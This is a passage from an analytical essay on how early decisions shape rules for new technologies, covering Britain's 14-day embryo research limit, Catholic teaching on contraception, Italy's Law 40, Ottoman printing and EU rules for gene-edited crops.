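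### When laboratories reached the limit

For about thirty years the rule barely constrained researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach the limit. Its stability in that period is therefore weak evidence that anyone agreed with the reasons behind it. In early 2016, two scientific papers showed that embryos could probably survive in the laboratory past the limit. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, the Council, an independent British body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, responded by holding a workshop on whether the original reasons were still sound. According to a 2026 briefing from the Council, scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway.

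Proposals for a later limit soon followed. The British philosopher John Harris argued for 21 days in 2016. BioEdge reported that he suggested the original rule reflected an arcane and outmoded system of values. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The same year the bioethicist Sophia McCully proposed 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended the same limit to the Dutch government in October 2023, on condition that researchers had no other way to answer their question, according to BioNews' *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*.

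McCully argues for a 28-day limit because of its benefits. Researchers can study tissue from abortions after about four weeks, but know very little about the two weeks before that. Filling the gap might help doctors prevent miscarriages, make IVF succeed more often and test whether gene editing is safe. She also uses the philosopher Elselijn Kingma's argument about moral status. After 14 days no doctor could successfully transfer a laboratory embryo to a womb, so it has no prospect of becoming a person, and two more weeks of growth don't change that.

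Blackshaw and Rodger reply that scientists have barely begun to use the second week, which became accessible only in 2016, and that an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in a womb. They also think Kingma's argument permits far too much, because it would apply equally to a 20-week fetus growing in a laboratory. They add that it would fail for embryos of any age if someone invented an artificial womb.

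Most of the arguments in the dispute would support a different limit if one took them alone:

| Consideration | Limit it would support |
|---|---|
| An embryo could become a person | no destructive research |
| Twins separate at the first cell division, if Herranz is right | about 1 day |
| Implantation ends | about 14 days |
| The primitive streak appears and twinning normally ends | about 14 days |
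| Conjoined twins can no longer form | about 21 days |
| The nervous system begins to form | about 22 days |
| Researchers can get tissue from abortions instead | about 28 days |
| Pain may become possible | about 12 weeks |
| People need a limit they can count and trust | the existing one |

The proposed 28-day limit is based on what material scientists can get from other sources. Nothing happens to the embryo at four weeks that would make it more worthy of protection than at three and a half. A 21-day limit would have been easier to defend on the committee's own grounds, since it falls just before the nervous system starts to form and allows for the rare conjoined twins. The 28-day limit has still attracted more official support, which suggests that the committee's markers now have little influence on people who want to change the rule.

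The committee's reasons also influence the limit's defenders less than one might expect. Blackshaw and Rodger say those reasons remain valid, but they also think the argument from twinning arguably supports a much earlier limit, and that the committee chose 14 days mainly for pragmatic reasons. Warnock herself opposed an extension in 2017, but by then her main reason was public trust. Critics had warned in the 1980s that the limit would be the first step on a slippery slope, and she thought moving it would seem to prove them right, especially as scientists had raised the question only when they became able to go further.

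The argument from trust has the great advantage of not depending on what the primitive streak means. But it would work just as well for any other limit that had been in force for thirty years. If Parliament had chosen 17 days in 1990, Warnock could have defended that limit in the same words.

### The position in 2026

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics and embryo research, wants the limit extended to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference held by PET, a charity that grew out of the Progress campaign and welcomed the proposal. But *House of Lords debate* (2026), HFEA's briefing for a June debate on fertility law, lists three areas for reform and leaves out the limit. The authority probably hadn't changed its mind, as the debate was mostly about the treatment of patients.

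The same briefing asked Parliament to keep the "special status of the embryo", on the grounds that its potential makes it different from all other human tissue. Carriline, Marshall and Walker appealed to the same potential in 1984 when they argued for no research at all. The HFEA therefore supports a value that all sixteen committee members accepted, gives the dissenters' reason for it and recommends twice the majority's limit. This isn't dishonest, because respect for a thing's potential can come in degrees. But the value is equally compatible with limits of 0, 14 and 28 days, so it can't have determined which limit was chosen.

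Speakers in the debate treated the limit in different ways (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend it by statutory instrument, a kind of regulation that Parliament can approve without passing a new Act. That would make the limit more like a tax threshold. The Bishop of Chelmsford said that it should stay because individuation and identity matter to moral status. She accepted that research between 14 and 28 days might help patients but still opposed it, so the committee's original reason still matters, at least to her.

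Baroness Blake, speaking for the government, said that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. Her answer concerned the whole Act, and she took no position on whether the limit should be two weeks or four. The limit could therefore remain in force because Parliament lacks time to change it, even if the arguments for it no longer hold.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is now conducting a much larger review. According to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, a working group is comparing policy options using evidence on the science, the ethics and public opinion. The organisers planned conversations with about 200 people from groups that medical research tends to overlook, and a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people chosen to reflect the population. The participants would not vote, and the Council does not intend to campaign for any outcome. It first promised its final report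 for summer 2026, then for the autumn. In early December its *Public dialogue*, a web page with fictional conversations about the rule, still presented the rule's future as an open question.

Rawls's test is whether each side would keep to the terms if it became dominant. By that test, a good many people on both sides fairly clearly treated 14 days as a truce. Opponents of research tried to ban it outright in 1985, when they had the votes in the Commons, and many researchers asked for more time once they could use it. The agreement that embryos are not ordinary tissue has lasted better. Even those who want 28 days usually want a licence, a good reason for each project and a fixed stopping point. That shared value probably explains why Britain has a limit, but the stability of the settlement, with some help from the parliamentary timetable, is a much better explanation of why the limit is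 still 14 days.

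## How much did churches and religious authority decide?

The Bishop of Chelmsford defended Britain's embryo limit in the House of Lords but had only one vote there. Other religious leaders have had far more influence over rules for new technologies. Some, like the theologian in the drone town, worked out what doctrine required of their own members, while others helped pass laws that bound everyone.

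### The pope's commission on birth control

The Catholic debate over the contraceptive pill left an unusually full record of religious reasoning about a new technology. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned any act that deliberately deprives sex of its power to create life. In 1951 Pius XII accepted that couples with serious reasons could restrict sex to the days when the woman was infertile. It was hard to say which ruling applied to the pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who helped to develop it, argued that it only extended the infertile days that nature provides.

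In 1963 John XXIII appointed six people to study the question. His successor, Paul VI, enlarged the commission to more than fifty, including doctors, economists and married couples, and in 1966 he put a group of cardinals and bishops in charge. By then most members wanted to change the teaching. The theologians voted 15 to 4 that contraception was not wrong in itself, and the bishops agreed 9 to 3, with 3 abstentions.

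The majority thought the purpose of the old rule was to protect the connection between marriage and children. They reasoned that a couple who raise several children and take the pill between births respect that connection over the marriage as a whole, even though particular acts are infertile. In 1951 the Church had already let couples plan sex for infertile days, and the majority saw no great moral difference between avoiding conception with a calendar and with a drug. Catholic teaching had also changed before. Augustine had criticised a rival sect for recommending sex only on infertile days, which Pius XII later accepted.

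The minority, whose main author was the American Jesuit John Ford, argued mostly from earlier teaching. Popes and bishops had condemned contraception for centuries and told married people that it was a grave sin. If they had been wrong about something so serious, Catholics would have little reason to trust them on anything else. It would also mean that in 1930 the Holy Spirit had guided not the pope but the Anglican bishops, who cautiously accepted contraception. The minority admitted that they had no conclusive argument from reason alone.

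Paul VI sided with the commission's minority in the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968). He wrote that the commission had not fully agreed and that some of its proposals departed from the Church's constant teaching. He also rejected the majority's main argument, that a couple's fertile acts could justify deliberately infertile ones. He held that every marital act had to remain open to procreation. He allowed couples to restrict sex to infertile days because this does not obstruct a natural process.

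Each side could claim to be extending the doctrine faithfully because the doctrine contained both a value and a rule. As long as every known method of contraception interfered with the act itself, Catholics seldom had to say which mattered more. The majority treated the rule the way Brandeis treated the ban on breaking into houses, as a means of protecting something that now needed different protection. The minority, like Taft, thought the rule was what the Church had taught. Later justices could overrule Taft with some embarrassment, but a church that claims divine guidance weakens that claim by admitting a mistake. The minority therefore saw the damage from a reversal as a theological reason to keep the teaching.

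Bargaining explains very little of this outcome. The majority lost because the commission could only advise the pope and its members had little to threaten him with. It is harder to tell whether Paul VI was protecting the doctrine or the authority of his office, because either motive would have led to the same decision, and he may not have seen them as separate.

*Humanae Vitae* bound only Catholics, and a great many of them ignored it. But in Ireland, a 1935 law banned the sale and import of contraceptives for everyone. An Irish Anglican whose own bishops had accepted contraception could not legally buy any. The Irish Parliament first relaxed the ban in 1979, and then only for people with a doctor's prescription. Voters and parties explain why the ban covered Anglicans, whatever the merits of the arguments about the nature of the marital act.

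### Italy's Law 40

Italy had no statute on IVF until 2004, and its private clinics had a reputation for doing whatever they liked. In 1994 a doctor in Rome helped a woman in her sixties to have a baby. The 2004 statute, Law 40, had the support of Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government and imposed some of the strictest rules in Europe. Its first article promised to protect the rights of everyone involved, including the "conceived".

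Berlusconi's coalition included a small Catholic party, but the bill also had support outside that party. The Christian Democrats, who had dominated Italian politics for decades, had dissolved in 1994, and Catholic politicians now sat on both sides of Parliament. Catholics in the opposition voted for the bill, while some of the government's secular members disliked it. The bishops could therefore appeal to both coalitions, since each needed to keep Catholic voters from moving to the other.

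The law's limits came from more than one source, which becomes clear if one asks what each of them was for:

| Limit in Law 40 | Needed to protect embryos? | Catholic teaching | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three embryos at a time, all transferred together | mostly yes, since it leaves no spares | rejects all IVF | struck down in 2009 |
| No donated eggs or sperm | no | rejects it | struck down in 2014 |
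| Treatment for infertile couples only | no | rejects all IVF | widened in 2015 |
| No destructive research on embryos | yes | rejects it | left to Parliament in 2016 |

The ban on donors is the most revealing part of the law. An embryo from a donated egg is in no more danger than any other, and the ban prevented some embryos from existing at all, so it is hard to explain as a way to protect embryos. Catholic teaching offers a reason, because it holds that a child should come from the union of its married parents. But the same teaching, which the Vatican had set out in 1987, also rejects IVF with a couple's own eggs and sperm, as well as treatment for unmarried couples, and Law 40 allowed both. A law that followed the doctrine strictly would have banned the clinics altogether. Law 40 looks more like what Catholic politicians could get a majority to accept, with doctrine guiding which exceptions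 it made.

Opponents collected enough signatures for a referendum in June 2005 on repealing the main limits. An Italian referendum of this kind is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, asked Catholics to stay at home rather than vote for the law, and the new pope, Benedict XVI, publicly supported the bishops.

Abstention was a clever tactic. Suppose 40 per cent of the electorate wants repeal, 15 per cent wants to keep the law and the rest won't vote in any case. If the law's supporters vote, turnout is 55 per cent and they lose heavily. If they stay at home, turnout is 40 per cent, the referendum fails for lack of a quorum and the law stands. The Church had already learned that open campaigning could fail, having lost the referendums on divorce in 1974 and abortion in 1981 by wide margins.

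About a quarter of the electorate voted in 2005, too few for a valid result, so the law stood even though large majorities of those who voted wanted repeal. The low turnout is poor evidence that the other three quarters agreed with Cardinal Ruini, or even paid attention to him. Two years earlier, a referendum on workers' protection against dismissal had drawn almost exactly the same turnout without the bishops campaigning for abstention, and no Italian referendum had been valid since 1995. Ruini's campaign may still have made a difference, since Italians had heard much more about embryos than about dismissal and might otherwise have voted in greater numbers.

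The Constitutional Court then removed much of what the voters had left in place. In 2009 it struck down the three-embryo limit, which made some women repeat hormone treatment and exposed others to the risk of multiple pregnancy. The judges held that a doctor should decide how many embryos to create for each patient, and that the law had never protected embryos absolutely, because it allowed some to be lost to achieve a pregnancy. In 2014 they struck down the ban on donors for couples who could not otherwise have children. They noted that richer couples were going abroad, and that the only competing interest was the future child's, which adoption law already had ways to protect.

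Between these rulings, the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an Italian couple who both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis. Law 40 barred them from testing embryos before transfer, but Italian law allowed the woman to abort a fetus with the disease. In 2012 the court found this inconsistent, so Law 40 failed the first of the historian's tests, which is to treat like cases alike. The inconsistency does not prove that the law's supporters were insincere. Many of them would have restricted abortion too, but they had lost that argument in 1981.

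In 2016 the court declined to strike down the ban on embryo research, saying that the balance between science and the embryo was for Parliament to settle. The limits it did strike down included one that did nothing for embryos and one that protected them at the expense of women's health. The ban it left in place was the limit that most directly expressed respect for the embryo.

### Comparing countries

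The political scientist Simon Fink has studied whether churches have this kind of influence generally. He measured the strictness of embryo research laws in 21 countries for *Live and let…?* (2005), and in *Politics as Usual or Bringing Religion Back In?* (Fink, 2008) he examined how parties, institutions, economic interests and religion influence such laws. Political scientists' usual explanations for public policy, including cultural ones, account fairly well for the differences among rich countries but fail for Germany.

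The four influences are hard to separate. Countries with many Catholics also tend to have Christian Democratic parties, so a strict law might come from the church, from the party or from voters who would have wanted it without either. With about twenty countries, two or three unusual cases can change the answer. The economic interests at stake may also be smaller than they sound. Biotechnology companies warn that strict laws drive research abroad, but Fink (2007), in *Ethics vs. Innovation?*, could confirm only part of the claim that such laws hold back innovation, so a government that sided with its bishops may have given up less than the companies said.

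Germany shows why the strictness of a law is a bad measure of a church's power. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create embryos for research. The churches supported strict rules, but so did many Greens and Social Democrats, who remembered what German doctors had done under the Nazis and distrusted the biotechnology industry. AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies Germany, describes a consensus between religious and secular forces there. In the United States, it found a division that went back to the abortion politics of the 1980s. Catholic and most Evangelical leaders opposed federal money for embryo research, while scientists, companies and patients' groups wanted it. The churches' position may therefore have prevailed in Germany without any religious power, because people with quite different reasons supported it too.

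Values alone do not explain the different stem cell rules in Germany and Britain either. *Path Dependence and Value-Driven Issues* (2011) notes that both countries wanted to protect human life and help the sick, and attributes the difference to the institutions they had inherited.

Fink (2009) calls churches "societal veto players", meaning groups outside Parliament whose opposition can stop a law. In this account, a church's strength depends on how many people it can mobilise, what it officially wants and how united it is. The Italian bishops in 2005 were united and wanted something definite, and the referendum rule meant they did not need to mobilise anyone.

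A second line of research examines whether such questions become a fight between parties at all. In *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, Christoffer Green-Pedersen, Isabelle Engeli and Lars Thorup Larsen divide Western Europe into two worlds. In the religious world, politicians treat abortion or same-sex marriage as part of a wider conflict between religious and secular parties, so the issue quickly becomes political. In the secular world no such conflict exists, and parties have little to gain by taking sides. Thomson (2013), in *Book Review*, summarises the book's stronger claim that these issues cause major conflict only where religious and secular parties already oppose each other.

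This theory explains who fights, but it does not predict that the religious side will win. The Netherlands has had powerful Christian Democratic parties for a century, yet in 2001 it became the first country to allow same-sex marriage, under its first government without Christian Democrats since 1918. Once a church's position is identified with one party, rival parties have a reason to reverse it when they take office. A church without a party of its own may do better, as the Italian bishops did when both coalitions wanted Catholic votes.

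Tests of the theory give it moderate support. *Is morality policy different?* (2013) examined abortion, capital punishment, euthanasia, assisted reproduction and same-sex marriage in 18 Western European democracies since the Second World War. The division into religious and secular party systems captured important differences in how governments handled these issues, but the results depended on how countries were classified. Italy after 1994, for example, is hard to classify because it had lost its large religious party but still had that party's voters. Hurka (2018) suggests that the theory would explain much more if it also accounted for where politicians settle an issue, particularly whether the parties or Parliament take charge. When party leaders leave a question to each member's conscience, as they did in Britain over embryos, a religious minority can influence individual votes without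 controlling any party.

### The sultan, the clerics and the printing press

A ruler may also protect religious authority for reasons of his own. In 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, the Ottoman sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to print books in Turkish, then written in Arabic script. Jews had printed in Hebrew in Istanbul since the 1490s, and Armenians had set up a press there in 1567.

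In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) attribute the delay to the sultan's need to collect taxes. People pay more willingly if they think their ruler has a right to collect, and Muslim scholars and judges, the *ulema*, could persuade them that he did. One sixteenth-century chief jurist even ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully take up to half of the crop. The ulema's authority rested on teaching in person. A student traditionally read a text aloud to his teacher until the teacher was satisfied that he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher, which would have made the clerics less useful to the sultan.

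The economists put the ruler's problem in a formula for his revenue:

$$R(\theta) = \beta_0 S_0\,\theta\,e^{\gamma\theta}$$

Here $S_0$ is what society produces without the new technology, and $\beta_0$ is the basic share the ruler can collect. $\theta$ measures how productively people may use the technology, starting at 1 for a complete ban. $\gamma$ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. When $\gamma$ is negative, revenue is highest at $\theta = -1/\gamma$, so the ruler prefers to stop there even if society could gain from a higher $\theta$.

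Suppose unrestricted printing would double what society produces, so that $\theta$ can go up to 2. The sultan should allow it freely if $\gamma$ is above −0.5 and ban it if $\gamma$ is below −1. Between those values, he should allow only some uses. If $\gamma$ is −0.8, for example, his best limit on $\theta$ is 1.25, which gives society a quarter of the possible gain.

This would explain why the Ottomans treated guns differently. Guns helped the sultan conquer land and helped his soldiers collect taxes, and the Janissaries, his standing infantry, were using them within a few decades. It would also explain why Europe printed sooner. European kings depended less on the Church by 1450, universities had already broken the monasteries' hold on book production, and a printer in trouble could move to the next state. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultan relented in the eighteenth century because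 the senior clergy had by then become a rather corrupt aristocracy and local notables had become a better source of support. Half of the 58 chief jurists between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families.

The comparison with guns is less helpful than it looks. An army without guns soon learns their value when it fights one that has them, but an empire faced no such military pressure to adopt printing. It could neglect printing for a long time even if no cleric objected.

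A more serious objection is that there may have been no ban. Many histories report that Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz searched for these decrees, and her former teacher, Blair (2023), describes what she found. The story goes back to André Thevet, a French priest who published it in 1584 without evidence and was unreliable on other subjects. Schwartz found only two sultans' decrees about printing, Müteferrika's permit and a 1588 decree that protected European merchants who sold printed books in Arabic.

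Coşgel and colleagues accept that nobody has authenticated the early decrees, but they think some severe restriction existed. They cite the permit of 1727, which promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". The phrase could refer to the end of a ban, but it would also be a normal way for a court official to welcome something new.

Travellers disagreed about whether the Turks banned printing, and why. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes a French visitor who wrote that Jews in Turkey could print in several languages but not in Turkish or Arabic. In 1560 an ambassador from Vienna reported that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if someone printed them. He said they also refused public clocks, for fear of weakening the men who called them to prayer. But Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had been a prisoner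 among the Janissaries, denied in a book of 1732 that printing was prohibited. He said the Turks wanted to protect the livelihood of the copyists, of whom he counted about ninety thousand in Istanbul. In his explanation, the copyists have the same role as the town's couriers, and religion has none. Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

If there was an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic script, it had gaps. Christians in Aleppo printed Arabic religious texts from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, printed from carved blocks. The government may have ordered them as part of a tax reform, which would mean it accepted printing for its own use, but they may also be forgeries.

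The clerics' conduct also fits the theory poorly. Dipratu (2024), in *Blessings of the Printed Work*, studied the endorsements that sixteen leading ulema wrote for Müteferrika. Most are vague compliments, but one former military judge praised the press for multiplying books without the trouble and cost of writing. In 1730 rebels overthrew the sultan, had his grand vizier executed and forced out the chief jurist. The press survived, and Dipratu credits the endorsements, since several signatories held high office afterwards. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that ulema checked the proofs of Müteferrika's books and that senior judges revived the press after his death.

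Dipratu warns that other scholars may have disapproved, since a printer with no opponents would probably not have needed sixteen testimonials. The testimonials also create a difficulty for the economists, who think the sultan could permit printing because the clergy had lost much of its power to legitimise things. Müteferrika still went to the clergy for legitimacy.

The restriction on subjects is better evidence of clerical influence. Müteferrika could print dictionaries, histories and books on astronomy, but nothing on religious law, the interpretation of the Koran, the sayings of the Prophet or theology. The ulema had most to lose in these subjects, and the restriction resembles the partial limit in the formula. But according to the decree, Müteferrika had left these subjects out of his own request. He had probably guessed what the ulema would refuse, in which case they influenced the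 rule without saying anything. There was also a respectable reason for caution, because a misprint in a holy text would appear in every copy.

Another explanation is that few people wanted the books. *Overlooked* (Nemeth, 2022) argues that early Arabic type was too ugly and that printing had to make a profit. Arabic letters join and change shape, and readers accustomed to fine handwriting disliked the European imitations. A printed edition of the philosopher Avicenna sat unsold in an Istanbul bookshop although it cost less than a manuscript. Nemeth also observes that sultans, scribes and conservative clerics were still present in the nineteenth century, when printing succeeded, so their presence can't explain the earlier failure by itself.

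Events after 1727 mostly support him. Müteferrika published only 17 books before he fell ill, and Istanbul's presses produced 33 in the whole century. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, we would expect more books. But religious books, which had sold so well in Europe, remained off limits until 1802. *Olmayanı Okumamak* (2023), whose title means roughly "not reading what does not exist", questions the low-demand explanation that many historians now accept. Yet even in the decade after 1831, when religious printing was legal and the state was promoting the industry, only 60 of the 278 books from the new presses were on religious subjects.

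The economists' theory has no independent measure of $\gamma$, the damage that printing would have done to the sultan's legitimacy. They infer that the damage was large mainly from the fact that the sultans did not allow printing, much as Stigler inferred intentions from effects. The inference is weaker still if no sultan ever considered the matter. Clerical influence probably explains which books Müteferrika could print, but the ugly type and the lack of buyers explain the long delay before his press at least as well.

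## How far do early decisions fix later ones?

Istanbul's Turkish presses printed no religious books until 1802, seventy-five years after Müteferrika left them out of his request. By then, any clerics he might have been worried about were almost certainly dead. This looks like path dependence, which the political scientist Paul Pierson attributes to what economists call *increasing returns*, where each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely (*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, 2000).

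Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere, and the early draws matter most. If the first ten draws are all red, the urn holds eleven red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red is about 92 per cent. If ten reds in a row come when the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, the expected final share rises only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

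In politics, early rules become harder to reverse mostly because of what people do in response to them. In the drone town, the fire brigade chose its ladders and the insurers set their prices on the assumption that nothing flies above the rooftops. Pierson thinks economists' usual advice to ignore money already spent is misleading here, because the ladders still work, and a town that repeals the 1911 by-law has to buy new equipment just to be as safe as it was before.

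Organisations also form around a rule. The town might acquire an inspector of rooftops and a firm that helps kite clubs apply for exemptions, and both would turn up when the council discussed repeal. Such bodies can last for decades. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled roughly 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years.

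A rule also lasts because people expect it to. Few people want to pay for a campaign they expect to lose, so if everyone thinks the by-law is permanent, few will organise against it.

Markets can sometimes escape a bad choice because a rival firm can offer something better, but a town has only one council. Politicians also tend to focus on the next election, while the costs of switching come early and the benefits late. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall due in 2010 because it was "some other guy's problem". People who write rules also often deliberately make them hard to change so that opponents can't undo them. Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes order everybody to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units, but he thinks this works mainly when switching costs are low.

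### The keyboard dispute

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with a bad choice. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of this. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters jammed if neighbouring type bars rose in quick succession. Later machines didn't jam, but typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and new typists learned what the offices had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy tests in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

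Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence in 1990. They found the Navy's tests badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak, a naval officer with a financial interest in his layout, was involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 had concluded that retraining typists was not worth the money. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that lock-in is a real failure only if somebody could have known at the time that another choice was better and could have acted on that knowledge. They thought markets should make such cases rare, because a person who sees a better product can patent it, borrow against it and sell it.

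Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right about keyboards. Pierson replies that their argument doesn't carry over to politics, since nobody can patent a better electoral law or sell shares in the repeal of a by-law. He adds that a mistake nobody could have foreseen still affects what happens later, and social scientists want to explain that even if no one was to blame. His reply shows that laws lack the market's ways of correcting bad choices, but not that any particular law is stuck. Two kinds of rule about biology offer a way to check.

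### Two ways to regulate a seed

In the 1980s, before any company was selling them, governments had to decide how to regulate plants with genes inserted from other species. In 1986 the Reagan administration published a framework under which existing agencies would apply existing laws and judge each product by its characteristics, regardless of how it was made. If a maize plant produces an insecticide, for example, the agency that regulates insecticides oversees it. In 1990 the European Community adopted a directive that instead covered organisms based on how they had been altered. Developers needed consent to release any *genetically modified organism* (GMO), whatever the alteration did.

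American farmers began planting modified soybeans in 1996, and about a dozen years later they made up nine-tenths of the crop. By then, seed companies and exporters had arranged their business around them. European farmers planted almost no modified crops except some insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. From about 1999, European supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands, and food companies in Germany and Austria built a trade on the label *Ohne Gentechnik* ("without genetic engineering"). That label would mean very little if the law didn't define what it excludes.

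The American system did not fully match its description. The Department of Agriculture regulated modified plants under a 1957 law against plant pests, so in practice it mainly covered plants made with DNA from a pest, usually a bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. A company that inserted the same gene with a "gene gun" could avoid the rules. The department confirmed this in 2011 for a lawn grass that tolerates weedkiller. Both early choices could therefore lead officials to treat two identical plants differently.

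The European directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the plants that turn out well. When the EU replaced the directive in 2001, it kept the definition of a GMO and the exemption. Gene editing with CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, then made it possible to change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species. A French farmers' union argued that the exemption did not cover such techniques. The EU court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought it could. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled for the union, holding that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record.

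Oddly, the EU regulated gene-edited plants in the same way as plants with foreign genes, but exempted plants bred with chemicals or radiation from those rules (Sørensen, 2026, *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques*). The Court's principle was to trust methods with a long history of use, but it applied that principle to a category from 1990. If the EU had judged plants by their traits, the question would not have arisen.

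### The new European law

In 2023 the European Commission proposed new rules for gene-edited plants, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Governments approved it by qualified majority on 21 April 2026, and Parliament followed on 17 June. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) describes the long disagreement before the governments' vote from a critic's point of view. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

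The law creates two categories of plants from *new genomic techniques* (NGTs). The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once a developer shows that a plant qualifies, the law treats it much like an ordinary one. Other NGT plants fall into category 2 and need a risk assessment and authorisation, as GMOs do. A plant that tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticide can't be in category 1, even if the change is small.

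| Trait | Random mutation by chemicals or radiation | Small change by gene editing | Gene from an unrelated species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a disease | ordinary plant | category 1 | GMO |
| Tolerates a weedkiller | ordinary plant | category 2 | GMO |

Parliament asked for those traits to be excluded, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*, which describes the reform as a move from regulating the process to regulating the final plant. The bottom row of the table shows that this move is incomplete. Crops that tolerate weedkillers encourage farmers to spray more, which is a respectable reason to restrict them. But farmers can spray just as much on a tolerant plant produced by radiation, which remains exempt, so the rule does not treat like cases alike.

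The 1990 rules still shape the law in other ways. Inf'OGM points out that legislators kept the existing definition of a GMO and added an exemption. Organic farmers may not use even category 1 plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no separate route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, so the old rules continue to govern them.

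Organisations that had grown up around the old rule went to court within weeks. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, published by GMWatch, which campaigns against GMOs, lists a case by the Slovak government (C-1034/26) and one by a German association of organic plant breeders and others (T-622/26). The German newspaper report *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU* (taz) describes a suit by eight GM-free companies and four farming associations. They argue that pollen from category 1 plants will get into their crops and that they could lose contracts and certificates. *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, urged the Austrian government to support Slovakia. Pierson would expect these groups to object. Their complaint has merit, because they built their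 businesses on a rule the EU had given them good reason to think would last.

### Trade and distrust

Protecting European farmers seems a weak explanation for the original European rules, although many Americans favour it. In 1990 there were no modified crops to keep out. The EU has since approved dozens of them for import, mostly as animal feed, while growing hardly any itself. A protectionist would be expected to do the reverse, although cheap imported soya does suit European livestock farmers. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, after the EU had approved no new modified crops for about five years. A panel found in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested a subtler version of the protectionist explanation in 2004. European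 chemical companies were strong in pesticides and behind in modified seeds, so they had little reason to fight strict rules. That could explain why the rules met so little resistance later, but it explains the original choice less well.

GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* gives public distrust as the reason Europe grew almost no modified crops. This explains the late 1990s well. In 1996 the British government admitted that a cattle disease it had called harmless to humans had probably killed people, and many Europeans stopped believing official assurances about food over the next few years. But the timing is a problem here too, because British supermarkets began selling tomato purée labelled as made from modified tomatoes that same year, and it sold well until the mood changed in about 1999. Denmark and Germany already had strong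 movements against genetic engineering in the 1980s, so distrust probably played some part in the adoption of the 1990 directive, but a much larger part in keeping it.

Distrust can fade, or at least governments can stop acting on it. Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*, a Greek article hostile to the reform, complains that Greece once led the resistance to new approvals, but its governing party's members of the European Parliament voted for the new law.

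England is the most useful comparison because it had the EU's rules until the United Kingdom left. It passed its own law on "precision bred" plants and animals in 2023. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from the British environment department, describes England's treatment of plants as similar to the EU's new category 1. England therefore reached much the same rule three years before the EU, with one parliament and a government majority, while the EU had to negotiate among 27 member states. Leaving the EU can't be the whole explanation, because Scotland and Wales also left but did not adopt the law, and British governments had always been friendlier to these crops than most. Still, this suggests that by the 2020s the EU's old rule survived in good part because it was hard to agree on another.

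### Stem cells and the calendar

Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Collecting the cells destroys an embryo about five days old, but the cells then multiply in a dish more or less indefinitely, so a few embryos can supply many laboratories for years.

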